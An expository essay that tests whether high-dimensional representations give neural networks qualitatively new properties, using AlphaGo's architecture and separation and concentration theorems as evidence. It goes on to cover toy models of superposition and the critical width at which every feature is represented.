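# Do high-dimensional representations give neural networks qualitatively new properties? The evidence, with AlphaGo as the test case

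## The claim, the AlphaGo programs and the meanings of "dimension"

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a position in a board game, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, which is called the layer's representation of the input. Just as three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, 300 numbers fix a point in a space of 300 dimensions, and researchers often describe representations as points in such spaces. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in that space. According to the philosophical essay *4. Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the first layer of an image network takes in pixels and represents edges, and the next layer represents combinations of edges.

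Modern networks use lists that are hundreds or thousands of numbers long. One argument about why this matters is, roughly, that spaces with very many dimensions have properties that small spaces lack, and that AlphaGo shows the effect. AlphaGo is the program with which the company DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. According to the argument, its large representations gave it a grasp of Go that earlier programs never had, so larger representations may bring sudden gains in what AI systems can do, with little warning from smaller systems.

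### Where the pieces come from

Each step of this argument has a serious writer behind it, though none of the three writers below makes the argument as a whole.

The geometry comes from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (2020), he starts from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about a two-dimensional world, and asks what it would be like to live in a space with a hundred dimensions, or a million. He wants to know why the networks of the 1980s worked. They had far more adjustable parameters than statistical theory allowed for such small training sets, yet they handled new examples well and training rarely got stuck. He looks for an explanation in high-dimensional geometry, where most places that might stall training are saddle points, which still have a direction that reduces the error, and good solutions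 are so common that he compares the search to one through "a haystack of needles". But the dimensions in this part of his article are mostly the network's parameters, not the numbers in a representation. He mentions AlphaGo once, as a success of learning from reward.

The idea that AlphaGo grasped Go in a new way comes from the computer scientist Michael Nielsen's *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, written shortly after the 2016 match. It compares AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions with a function that combined more than 8,000 factors and contained much chess knowledge that people had written in. Nobody had managed to write such a function for Go, where strong players say vaguely that a position has "good shape". AlphaGo's networks learned one from games, and Nielsen thought that this captured something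 very like a player's intuition. He also warned that "intuition" covers many mental activities and that success with one kind does not guarantee success with the rest. The difference he emphasizes is that AlphaGo learned its function. He makes no argument from dimension, and his example would not support one well, since Deep Blue's function already combined thousands of factors.

The link to sudden gains comes from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. His *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) draws on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. The introduction to Steinhardt's series, *More Is Different for AI*, argues that machine learning has already gone through such changes as it grew and will go through more. This growth includes more data, more computing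 power and cheaper storage, so the argument is not specifically about the size of representations. Some accounts of emergence instead link it to a reduction in dimension. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), for example, defines emergence by the possibility of replacing a high-dimensional mechanism with a lower-dimensional description.

### Go and the AlphaGo programs

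In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. All stones are worth the same, so a program cannot tell who is ahead by adding up pieces, as it roughly can in chess. Go also has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess, so a program cannot search every line of play. *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, an article on the Czech technology site smartmania.cz, gives the number of possible positions as about 2.1 × 10^170. That number has little to do with dimension, because a list of only 361 entries, each empty, black or white, can take about 10^172 forms.

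People still disagree about how remarkable the program was. In March 2026 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, marked the tenth anniversary of the match with a post (reported by Kyunghyang Shinmun in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*). He picked out move 37 of the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake, as a sign that AI could find entirely new strategies. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, also dwells on move 37, but describes AlphaGo as a combination of "fairly standard pieces" that most of her Cornell students would recognise. Both may be right, since a program built from standard parts can still produce surprising moves.

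The version of AlphaGo described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) combines two neural networks with a tree search. The policy network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. The team first trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, and it then predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time in games outside its training set. They trained a copy further by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network has a similar structure but produces a single number, an estimate of who will win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share an outcome. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, largely solved this problem.

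Monte Carlo tree search uses both networks to look ahead. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the program stores the number of visits *N*, the average value *Q* of the positions it has reached through that move, and the policy network's probability *P*. A simulation starts at the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

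The bonus *u* steers the search towards moves that the policy network rates highly. It shrinks with each visit, so in the long run the choice depends mainly on the measured value. At the edge of the explored tree, AlphaGo scores the new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played from there to the end. It then updates the averages along the path. When its search time is up, it plays the move it has visited most often.

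A raw network plays the move the policy network rates highest, without any search. This matters because the question is about representations, which are in the networks, whereas AlphaGo won its matches using the networks and search together.

"AlphaGo" is also the name of a family of programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, explains how the first four programs differ. AlphaZero followed later that year and extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

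| Program | Best-known result | Networks | Learned from | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | Separate policy and value networks | Human games, then self-play | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Two larger networks, each with 12 layers of 256 channels | Human games, then self-play | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 | One network, 256 channels | Human games, then self-play | Yes |
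| AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee and 89–11 against Master | One network, 256 channels | Self-play from random moves | No |
| AlphaZero | Superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go | One network for each game | Self-play from random moves | No |

A channel, which the AlphaGo papers call a filter, is one number that the network computes by the same rule at every point of the board. The width of a Go network is the number of channels at each point. AlphaGo Lee, Master and Zero all have a width of 256, so the 100–0 result did not come from wider layers. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, mention the simpler input, the single network and the removal of rollouts as improvements, but give most of the credit to the new training algorithm.

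DeepMind compared the programs by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185.

### Five things called "dimension"

Much of the confusion around the claim arises because "dimension" has several meanings. AlphaGo Zero is a good example for separating them because its developers published the full design.

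The input size is the number of values the network receives. AlphaGo Zero receives 17 planes, each with a 0 or a 1 for each of the board's 361 points. Eight planes mark the current player's stones now and at the seven previous time steps, eight mark the opponent's, and one gives the colour to play. That makes 17 × 361 = 6,137 numbers. This total depends partly on how the game is encoded, since leaving out the history planes would make it much smaller for the same board.

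A layer's width is how many numbers it has available. For Go networks, people quote the width per board point, which is 256 in AlphaGo Zero. Over the whole board of 361 points, a layer computes 256 × 361 = 92,416 numbers, about fifteen times as many as there are in the network's input.

The number of parameters is the number of adjustable weights that training has to set. Each channel in the main body of the network takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of all 256 channels in the layer below, so one layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. The published design works out to about 23 million parameters for the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which has 20 blocks of layers, and about 46 million for the 40-block version, which has the same width. Doubling the width would roughly quadruple the number of parameters. When a wide network beats a narrow one, the cause may therefore be the extra parameters,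 or the extra computation they require, rather than the width itself.

Effective dimension is the number of directions along which a network's activations actually vary. A weather station that reports the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit sends two numbers, but they always change together, so their effective dimension is one. The number of features is the number of properties that a network represents. It can exceed the width if the directions for different features overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

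92,416 is an upper limit, and the network may use far fewer independent directions. All of those numbers are computed from the same 6,137 inputs, but that alone doesn't limit them to 6,137 directions, because a curved surface can bend through more directions than it has dimensions. A coiled wire, for example, has only length but takes up three dimensions of space. There are other reasons to expect a lower figure. Each channel applies the same rule at every point, and the patches used for neighbouring points mostly overlap, so their values tend to vary together. Positions from real games are also a tiny and orderly part of all possible boards. And training doesn't force the 256 channels to differ from one another, so some may be near copies or may rarely respond. Only measurements on the trained network can show how many directions it uses.

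### Three senses of "qualitatively new"

The phrase "qualitatively new" is as slippery as "dimension". It can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

A new possibility is something that a network can do above a certain dimension and provably cannot do below it. Similarly, on a flat square field, a road joining the north and south sides must meet any road joining the east and west sides, however much they wind. A bridge lets them cross without meeting by using the third dimension. Establishing a new possibility takes a proof that the smaller space is too small and a construction that works in the larger one. A single narrower network that does the same job would refute a claim that the larger dimension is necessary. A narrow network that fails after training is much weaker evidence than a proof, because training may have missed a solution.

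A threshold change means that some measured quantity follows one rule below a critical width and another above it. When a bucket sits under a running tap, for example, the amount of water on the floor stays at zero until the bucket is full, then grows as fast as the tap runs. The amount never jumps, but the rule it follows changes at a definite point. To show this in networks, researchers would have to train many of them at closely spaced widths, keep everything else as equal as they can, and find the bend at about the same width with more than one way of scoring. A smooth curve across the whole range would count against a threshold. Comparing one wide network with one narrow one cannot show whether a threshold exists, however far apart their scores are.

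Failed extrapolation means that nobody could have predicted the behaviour of large networks from that of small ones. For example, suppose a savings account pays 5% a year. A saver who watches it for two years and extends the growth in a straight line will expect about three times the deposit after forty years, but the balance will be about seven times the deposit. The interest rate stayed the same, and the error came from assuming that the growth was linear. Evidence for failed extrapolation would be a forecast that researchers made from small networks before they saw the large one, and that missed badly. An accurate forecast would count against it. This is the weakest of the three senses because it depends on the forecaster, and a better curve might have predicted the result. A missed forecast also doesn't show that width was the cause if the larger network had more data and more training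 as well.

One of these senses can apply without the others. A threshold can be predictable, since anyone who measures the bucket can say in advance when it will overflow. A proof that large spaces allow something new does not show that a trained network uses it, let alone that the network's performance will jump when it does.

The test is stricter for AlphaGo than for networks in general, because AlphaGo's strength could also have come from search, better training or more layers. The claim would gain support if a wider Go network, with the same search and training and a similar number of parameters, played much better than a narrow one, and if its activations represented Go concepts that the narrow network had too few dimensions to represent. It would lose support if narrow networks played as well as wide ones once they had more layers or better training.

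## What mathematics proves about high-dimensional spaces

Mathematicians can prove how points and directions behave in a space of *d* dimensions, so part of the claim needs no experiment. High-dimensional spaces do differ from low-dimensional ones, sometimes enormously, but most of the differences grow smoothly with *d*. The proofs also usually concern points scattered at random, whereas training determines where a network's points lie.

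### Nearly perpendicular directions

Ordinary space has at most three directions at right angles to one another, and a space of *d* dimensions has at most *d*. Moving a point along one of these directions doesn't change its position along the others. So if a network represents each feature as a direction, a layer of width *d* can keep up to *d* features completely separate. It can represent more only if some of them interfere with each other.

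The cosine of the angle between two directions measures this interference. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. For two directions chosen at random, the cosine averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√*d*. If the space is rotated so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random arrow of length 1. The squares of the arrow's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine's typical size is therefore 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.06 in 256 and 0.01 in 10,000. Two random directions in ordinary space can form almost any angle, but in 10,000 dimensions they are almost always within two degrees of a right angle. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) recounts that Maxwell used this effect to work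 out how fast the molecules of a gas move.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows at least exponentially with its dimension *d*. *Some insights from high-dimensional spheres* (Kůrková, 2019) derives this from the size of a polar cap, the part of a sphere that lies within some angle of a chosen direction. The cap where the cosine of that angle is at least ε covers at most a fraction e^(−*d*ε²/2) of the sphere. If we pick directions one by one, each choice rules out the cap around it and the cap on the opposite side, and there is room for another direction until the caps cover the whole sphere. At least ½ e^(*d*ε²/2) directions therefore fit.

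Despite this exponential growth, the guaranteed number of directions can be small when the dimension and the permitted overlap are small. If cosines of up to 0.3 are acceptable (angles between about 73 and 107 degrees), the formula guarantees some 50,000 directions at *d* = 256, the width of AlphaGo Zero. If the limit is 0.1, it guarantees fewer than two, even though 256 exactly perpendicular directions exist. At *d* = 10,000, the same limit allows more than 10^21. These figures are minimums, and a careful arrangement may fit more. Small overlaps also add up. If a hundred features are active at once in 256 dimensions, each with a typical overlap of 0.06 and a random sign, their combined interference is about 0.6, compared with 1 for the feature being read. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

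All of this happens gradually, with no critical dimension. Doubling *d* shrinks the typical cosine by a factor of 1.4, whether *d* is 10 or 10,000. Fitting a fixed number of directions within a fixed tolerance requires a minimum dimension, so each extra dimension does bring new possibilities in the strict sense. But the required dimension rises slowly. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, describe it as proportional to the logarithm of the number of directions. With cosines of up to 0.3, about 51 more dimensions are enough to guarantee ten times as many directions.

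### Shrinking a space and computing in one

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, follows from the same geometry and is almost evidence against the claim. A suitable projection can move *N* points from a space with any number of dimensions, even a million, into about 8 ln *N* / ε² dimensions while changing every squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε. The projection can use randomly chosen directions. Each direction gives a rough measurement of a distance, and averaging many measurements makes the errors small. There are about *N*²/2 distances to preserve, but the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of directions, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*. For a tolerance of 10%, about 5,500 dimensions are enough for a thousand points and about 11,000 for a million.

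If only the distances between a given set of points matter, a huge space offers little advantage over a moderately large one. The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman raised this point in a comment on the 2018 article by Gorban and his co-authors. *Symphony of high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2019), written in reply, concedes that the brain's world may turn out to be low-dimensional.

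Pentti Kanerva's hyperdimensional computing uses random high-dimensional vectors, typically lists of about 10,000 bits. For example, the words "colour", "shape", "size", "red", "round" and "small" might each have their own random list. To record that the colour is red, a program compares the lists for "colour" and "red" position by position, and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. It does the same for "shape" and "round" and for "size" and "small", then merges the three results by keeping the most common bit at each position. The result is a single list of 10,000 bits that contains the whole description.

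We look up the colour by combining this record with the list for "colour" in the same way as before. The result agrees with the list for "red" in about 7,500 positions. An unrelated list would agree in about 5,000, give or take 50, so there is practically no risk of confusion. With lists of only 20 bits, the right word would agree in about 15 positions, but so would about 2% of unrelated words, or do better. In a vocabulary of a hundred words, about two wrong words would therefore match at least as well as the right one.

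High dimension makes this method practical, but the improvement is again gradual, because the gap between right and wrong answers, relative to chance variation, grows as √*d*. Kanerva also deliberately chooses random lists, and training a network on Go need not produce lists of that kind.

### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

The simplest way to read a yes-or-no answer from a representation is to multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total is positive. Geometrically, this places a flat boundary through the origin, with the "yes" points on one side. A linear probe, a classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's activations, works essentially this way.

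In some classification tasks, a flat boundary cannot separate the classes until the space gains a dimension. For example, if the four corners of a square centred on the origin, with sides parallel to the axes, are labelled so that opposite corners match, no straight line separates the two labels. Adding the product of each corner's two coordinates as a third coordinate solves the problem. The product is positive for one pair of opposite corners and negative for the other, so a flat plane separates them. This works only because the product is a nonlinear combination of the original coordinates. If the third coordinate were their sum, the four points would still lie in one plane, and no flat boundary would separate the labels. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, used this idea in a general proof in 1962. According to Grechuk and colleagues, he showed that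 with enough extra features of this kind, a perceptron can solve any classification problem, at least on its training set.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a flat boundary succeeds. There are 2^*N* ways to label *N* points "yes" or "no". If no *d* of the points lie on a single flat boundary through the origin (the condition of "general position"), the number of labellings that a boundary can produce is

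2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d* − 1)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Cover's argument adds the points one at a time. Every labelling that was possible before remains possible with the new point on one side of the boundary or the other. Some allow both, namely those whose boundary can pass through the new point without crossing an old one. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension fewer to move in. The number of labellings that allow both is therefore the count for the old points in *d* − 1 dimensions, and repeating this step gives the formula.

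Dividing the formula by 2^*N* gives the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When there are no more points than dimensions, this chance is 1, so a flat boundary can produce every labelling. The chance is exactly one half at *N* = 2*d*. The share of heads tends to be closer to 50% in a long series of tosses than in a short one, so the drop around *N* = 2*d* is steeper in spaces with more dimensions.

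| Points per dimension | Share of labellings possible, *d* = 10 | Share of labellings possible, *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | 99.998% |
| 1.8 | 69% | 93% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | About 3 in a billion |

This result is the best example here of a sharp change. *N* dimensions allow every labelling of *N* points in general position, which fewer dimensions cannot do. The result also includes something close to a threshold, which becomes a true jump in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. But the critical width is half the number of points, so it grows with the dataset. The AlphaGo team trained its value network on 30 million positions. A linear classifier would need about 15 million dimensions to produce half of all possible win/loss labellings of those positions. A layer of AlphaGo Zero has only 92,416 dimensions, even counted over the whole board.

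AlphaGo could manage with far fewer because it had to learn only the real labelling, and real results have plenty of structure. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an essay on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally probable, which is never true in practice and becomes less plausible as the data set grows. The essay concludes that such theories are almost useless for pattern recognition. That seems too harsh, because the count does measure how much a linear reader can memorise, though not how well it will judge positions it has never seen, as a Go player must.

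### Cutting off one point, and neurons for single concepts

Separating one point from all the others is much easier than separating points according to an arbitrary labelling. On a disc full of random points, a straight line can isolate only those near the edge, but in a high-dimensional ball almost every point is near the edge. The region within about 71% of the radius from the centre contains half the area in two dimensions but less than a million-billionth of the volume in a hundred.

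Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, turned this into a guarantee. For each random point in a ball, they place a flat boundary at right angles to the line from the centre to that point, 71% of the way out to the surface. The region beyond the boundary is so small that another random point hardly ever falls into it. With 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, the chance that every point can be separated from all the rest in this way is above 99%. The number of points their formula allows doubles with every four extra dimensions. It is only two in 20 dimensions, although in their simulations the points were often easier to separate than the formula suggests. Separating one particular point from the rest is easier still. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) gives a probability of about 0.996 that a random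 point in 50 dimensions can be separated from a billion others.

The practical aim was to repair AI systems without retraining them. When a system makes a mistake, an engineer can treat its internal state at that moment as a point, separate that point from the states in which the system worked well, and override the answer there.

These guarantees depend on how the points are distributed. The 2017 proofs require independent random points, spread evenly through a ball or with independent coordinates in a cube. Kůrková objected that independence is a strong assumption and that real data often satisfy neither condition, though she noted that some versions of the results hold without them. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point to Gorban privately, calling real data "extremely non-random". In their 2019 reply, Gorban and colleagues acknowledged a gap between theory and practice,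 but said their newer theorems no longer needed independence or an even spread. The main remaining condition is that no region of very small volume contains a large share of the data. Gorban and colleagues propose handling any such regions separately with nonlinear methods.

The newer theorems are more flexible. In one presented by Grechuk and colleagues, the existing points can lie anywhere in the ball and only the new point has to be random. In 100 dimensions, a boundary can then separate the new point from about 828,000 others with 99% probability, even if its distribution is up to 3 trillion times denser in places than an even spread. That is a modest allowance in 100 dimensions, because squeezing an even spread into a ball with three quarters of the radius makes it 3 trillion times denser. If every point has to be separable from every other, the guaranteed number falls to about 900.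 For "log-concave" distributions, which include the bell curve and the exponential, the number grows with the exponential of √*d* instead of *d*. Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, tightened the estimates for points in a spherical shell to make clearer where the theorems apply.

The condition also rules out data that have many coordinates but vary in only a few ways, so the relevant quantity is closer to a network's effective dimension than to its width.

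The same group applied the theorems to the brain. An idealised neuron adds up its weighted inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold, so it draws a flat boundary too. If a boundary can isolate one point, a single neuron can respond to one stimulus and ignore the rest. *High-dimensional brain* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2017) offered this as an explanation of recordings from human patients in which one neuron responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people and places. Some such neurons also respond to a person's written name, and neuroscientists call these concept cells. They are a minority even among selective neurons. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of the 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name.

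Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2020), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, come closest to the claim about high-dimensional representations. They simulated neurons that receive random stimuli, each a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one per input. Learning turns a neuron's weights towards a stimulus that it already responds to. With many inputs, the other stimuli are nearly perpendicular to that one, so the neuron stops responding to them. Learning produced almost no selective neurons when there were few inputs, but made nearly all of them selective when there were more. They call this an "explosive emergence of selective behavior" at a critical dimension of 15–30, and suggest that neurons made a qualitative leap as they evolved to receive more inputs. The paper's 2019 preprint puts the critical dimension at 10–20 and adds a second transition at about 500–1,000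 inputs, where neurons start to associate several unrelated stimuli.

The paper's own formula explains the step. If a neuron ignores any one other stimulus with probability *p*, it ignores all the others in a set of *L* with probability *p*^(*L* − 1). With 400 stimuli, only about 2% of neurons are fully selective at *p* = 99%, but 67% are at 99.9% and 96% at 99.99%. A smooth improvement in *p* looks like a sudden leap because a fully selective neuron must ignore all 399 other stimuli. The position of the step also depends on the number of stimuli, so the neuron itself has no single critical dimension. According to the formula, half the neurons become selective at around 15 inputs if there are 400 stimuli, but at around 35 if there are a million.

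This result can't explain AlphaGo's advantage over weaker Go programs either. Each channel in AlphaGo Zero has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 inputs, well beyond both transitions, but a network with only four channels would still have 36 inputs per channel. Many inputs vary together, so the effective number is lower, but even a modest Go network would probably pass the first transition.

"Concept" also has a limited meaning in this model. In the demonstration, the stimuli were 48 sound waves representing 12 musical notes at different phases. A second layer of neurons learned to respond to a note whatever its phase, but it grouped the waves because their signals overlapped in a simulated short-term memory. A Go network isn't shown all the positions with "good shape" one after another, so it has to learn on its own which positions belong together.

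In the same commentary, Kůrková finds AlphaGo Zero's victory unsurprising because a computer can play more games against itself in a couple of days than a person can in a lifetime. Her discussion of AlphaGo Zero doesn't appeal to dimension.

### Saddle points and the space of weights

Sejnowski's argument about training concerns a different space, in which each point is a complete setting of a network's weights. If the network's error at each point is pictured as height, training moves downhill. It can stall wherever the ground is level, either at the bottom of a valley or at a saddle point, which is shaped like a mountain pass.

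At a valley bottom, the ground curves upwards in every direction. If a coin toss decided the curvature in each independent direction, one level point in four would be a valley bottom with two weights, and fewer than one in 10^30 with a hundred. Real curvatures are not independent coin tosses, so Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, relied on more careful results from statistical physics and random matrix theory. In the random landscapes that physicists had studied, level points with a high error usually have many ways down, and those with few or none tend to have an error close to the lowest possible, so bad valleys are rare. However, saddle points, which curve up in some directions and down in others, lie among high plateaus where training slows dramatically and can seem to have reached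 a valley. The researchers therefore designed a method to escape saddle points faster.

Later work limited the argument in two ways. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir, 2018) proved that bad valleys exist in some simple networks with 6 to 20 neurons, however many inputs the networks have. In the paper's experiments, adding a few more neurons than the task required removed most of the bad valleys. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Simon Du and colleagues, 2017) showed that plain downhill movement can take extremely long to get past a series of saddles, though small random disturbances solve the problem. The good behaviour of large networks thus seems to depend on spare neurons and the training method, and does not follow from a high-dimensional landscape alone.

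The argument also has little bearing on representations, because a deep, narrow network can have as many weights as a shallow, wide one. The 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero, for example, trains in a weight space with twice as many dimensions as the 20-block version, yet its layers are no wider. Wider layers add weights, which may make a good solution easier to find. If so, a wide network could beat a narrow one even if the narrow one had enough room to represent everything it needed.

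### Random points and learned points

In these theorems, success means that every point is easy to separate from all the others, but for a Go network this can be a failure. If the representation of each position were nearly perpendicular to every other, the network could memorise the result of each game but would learn nothing from one position about another. Something like this happened when the AlphaGo team trained the value network on complete human games. Unlike a set of random points, a useful representation has to place positions with similar prospects close together, even when their stones differ.

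Random points also differ very little along any single direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random point of length 1 could lie anywhere from −1 to 1 along a chosen direction, but it almost always lies within 0.03 of zero. If a network represents "Black is winning" as a direction, board positions have to spread out along it much more than this, or small overlaps with other features will obscure the differences between them. So training has to produce representations that aren't random in the way the theorems assume, at least for the features that matter most.

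This can work in the network's favour, because training may find better arrangements than chance would. For example, two features that never occur together can share a direction with little loss, a possibility that theorems about random directions don't cover. But training can also leave much of the space unused. If the activations of a 100-dimensional layer filled only 50 of its dimensions, the number of points in Gorban and Tyukin's guarantee would fall from 2.7 million to fewer than 500, even though the layer would be just as wide.

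## Small trained models in which the width is varied

Theorems about random points do not show how training uses the available dimensions. This is hard to study in a full-size network because nobody has a list of the features it should represent. Researchers therefore train very small models on artificial data, where they choose the features and can count how many the model represents at each width.

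### The toy model of superposition

Most of this work uses a model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. In any one input most features are at zero, and the rest have a random strength between 0 and 1. The model has to pass this list through a hidden layer of only *m* numbers and then reconstruct it:

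*h* = *Wx*, *y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The matrix *W* assigns each feature a direction in the hidden space, and *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To recover a feature, the model computes how far *h* extends along that feature's direction and adds a constant bias *b*. The ReLU function turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the squared error between *y* and *x*.

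Suppose a model has two features and a hidden layer of a single number, *h*. It could store *x*₁ − *x*₂, which gives the features opposite directions. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then *h* is 0.8. Without the ReLU, the model correctly returns 0.8 for the first feature but returns −0.8 for the second, which should be 0. Scaling both outputs down reduces the error in the second but makes the first too small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, so the model gains nothing over storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. More generally, a linear layer of *m* numbers can preserve at most *m* features' worth of variation. If some features matter more than others, it does best to keep the *m* most important and drop the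 rest.

The ReLU turns the false −0.8 into 0, so both answers are right. The model now fails only when both features are active. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give *h* = 0.3, and the model returns 0.3 and 0. If each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, both are active in only about one in 200 of the inputs that contain any active feature. Shi and colleagues say that the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. Going from *m* features to more than *m* therefore depends on the ReLU and on sparse features, and it already works in one dimension.

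Elhage and colleagues mostly varied how sparse and how important the features were, and found abrupt changes. With two features and one hidden dimension, the best solution jumps from ignoring the less important feature to storing both in opposite directions. In models with 400 equal features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs (half a dimension per feature), triangles (two thirds) and pentagons (two fifths). In another experiment, five features formed a pentagon in two dimensions. When one of them became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes were probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model.

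All of these jumps came from changes in the data. Doubling the width (the number of hidden dimensions) just doubled the number of features the model learned, as long as features far outnumbered dimensions.

### The width at which every feature fits

That doubling has to stop when the features run out. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied what happens then. In their main experiment, they trained the toy model at many widths with 10,000 equally important features, each active in 0.5% of inputs, so an input contained 50 active features on average. Active features had strengths between 0 and 2. They drew fresh random inputs at every training step, so the models never ran short of data.

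In narrow models, the features split into two groups, even though they all had the same statistics in the data. Some had vectors of substantial length, so the model could recover them, while the others had vectors of length close to zero and were effectively lost. As the width increased, the models represented more of the features, until they represented all of them.

The effective number of represented features is

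*r* = (Σ *s*ᵢ²)² / Σ *s*ᵢ⁴,

where *s*ᵢ is the length of feature *i*'s direction. If *k* features have the same length and the rest have none, *r* equals *k*. The fraction *r*/*n* serves as what physicists call an order parameter, a quantity that shows which phase a system is in. It rises with width, reaches 1 at the critical width and stays there.

The critical width comes from a trade-off between two sources of error. Leaving a feature out adds the same error at any width, because the model misses the feature whenever it occurs. Representing it adds interference, which shrinks as the width grows. With typical overlaps of 1/√*m*, 50 active features disturb any one reading by about 0.5 at a width of 265 and by about 0.26 at a width of 1,000, compared with an average strength of 1 for an active feature. The noise also reaches the 9,950 or so inactive features. A negative bias keeps most of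 them at zero, but it also lowers the readings of active features, and it must be stronger when there are more inactive features for each active one.

Balancing these costs gives a critical width of the order of

*m** ~ *E* ln(*n*/*E*),

where *E* is the average number of active features. For the main experiment, this is 50 × ln(200), or about 265. The result holds only up to a constant factor. In the more detailed calculation by Guo and colleagues, that factor happens to be 1 for the strengths they used, and their results for fully represented models in this setting start at a width of 350. The constant is not reliable, though, because it changes in the wrong direction when the strengths become more or less varied. The team also didn't try to locate the critical point precisely.

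The number of features active at once matters much more than the total number. Doubling the active features from 50 to 100 raises the formula's result to 461, whereas the total would have to grow about a hundredfold, to a million, to have a similar effect (495). The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from a few measurements, where it describes how many random measurements are enough to recover a list of *n* numbers with only *E* nonzero entries.

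The loss, which is the average squared error, follows a different law on each side. Far below the critical width, most of the error comes from features that the model ignores. For the strengths in this experiment, the loss is then about 4*E*/(3*n*), which is proportional to the number of active features and hardly depends on width. Far above the critical width, the error comes from interference, and the loss is about

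2*E*² ln(*n*/*E*) / (3*mn*).

Doubling the width then halves the loss. Doubling the number of active features makes it about 3.5 times as large.

This is the clearest example so far of a threshold change. The lengths of the directions, the biases, the fraction of represented features and the loss all change their behaviour at around the same width. But the transition is continuous. The fraction of represented features rises to 1 without jumping, and the loss curve bends. The bend is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large model.

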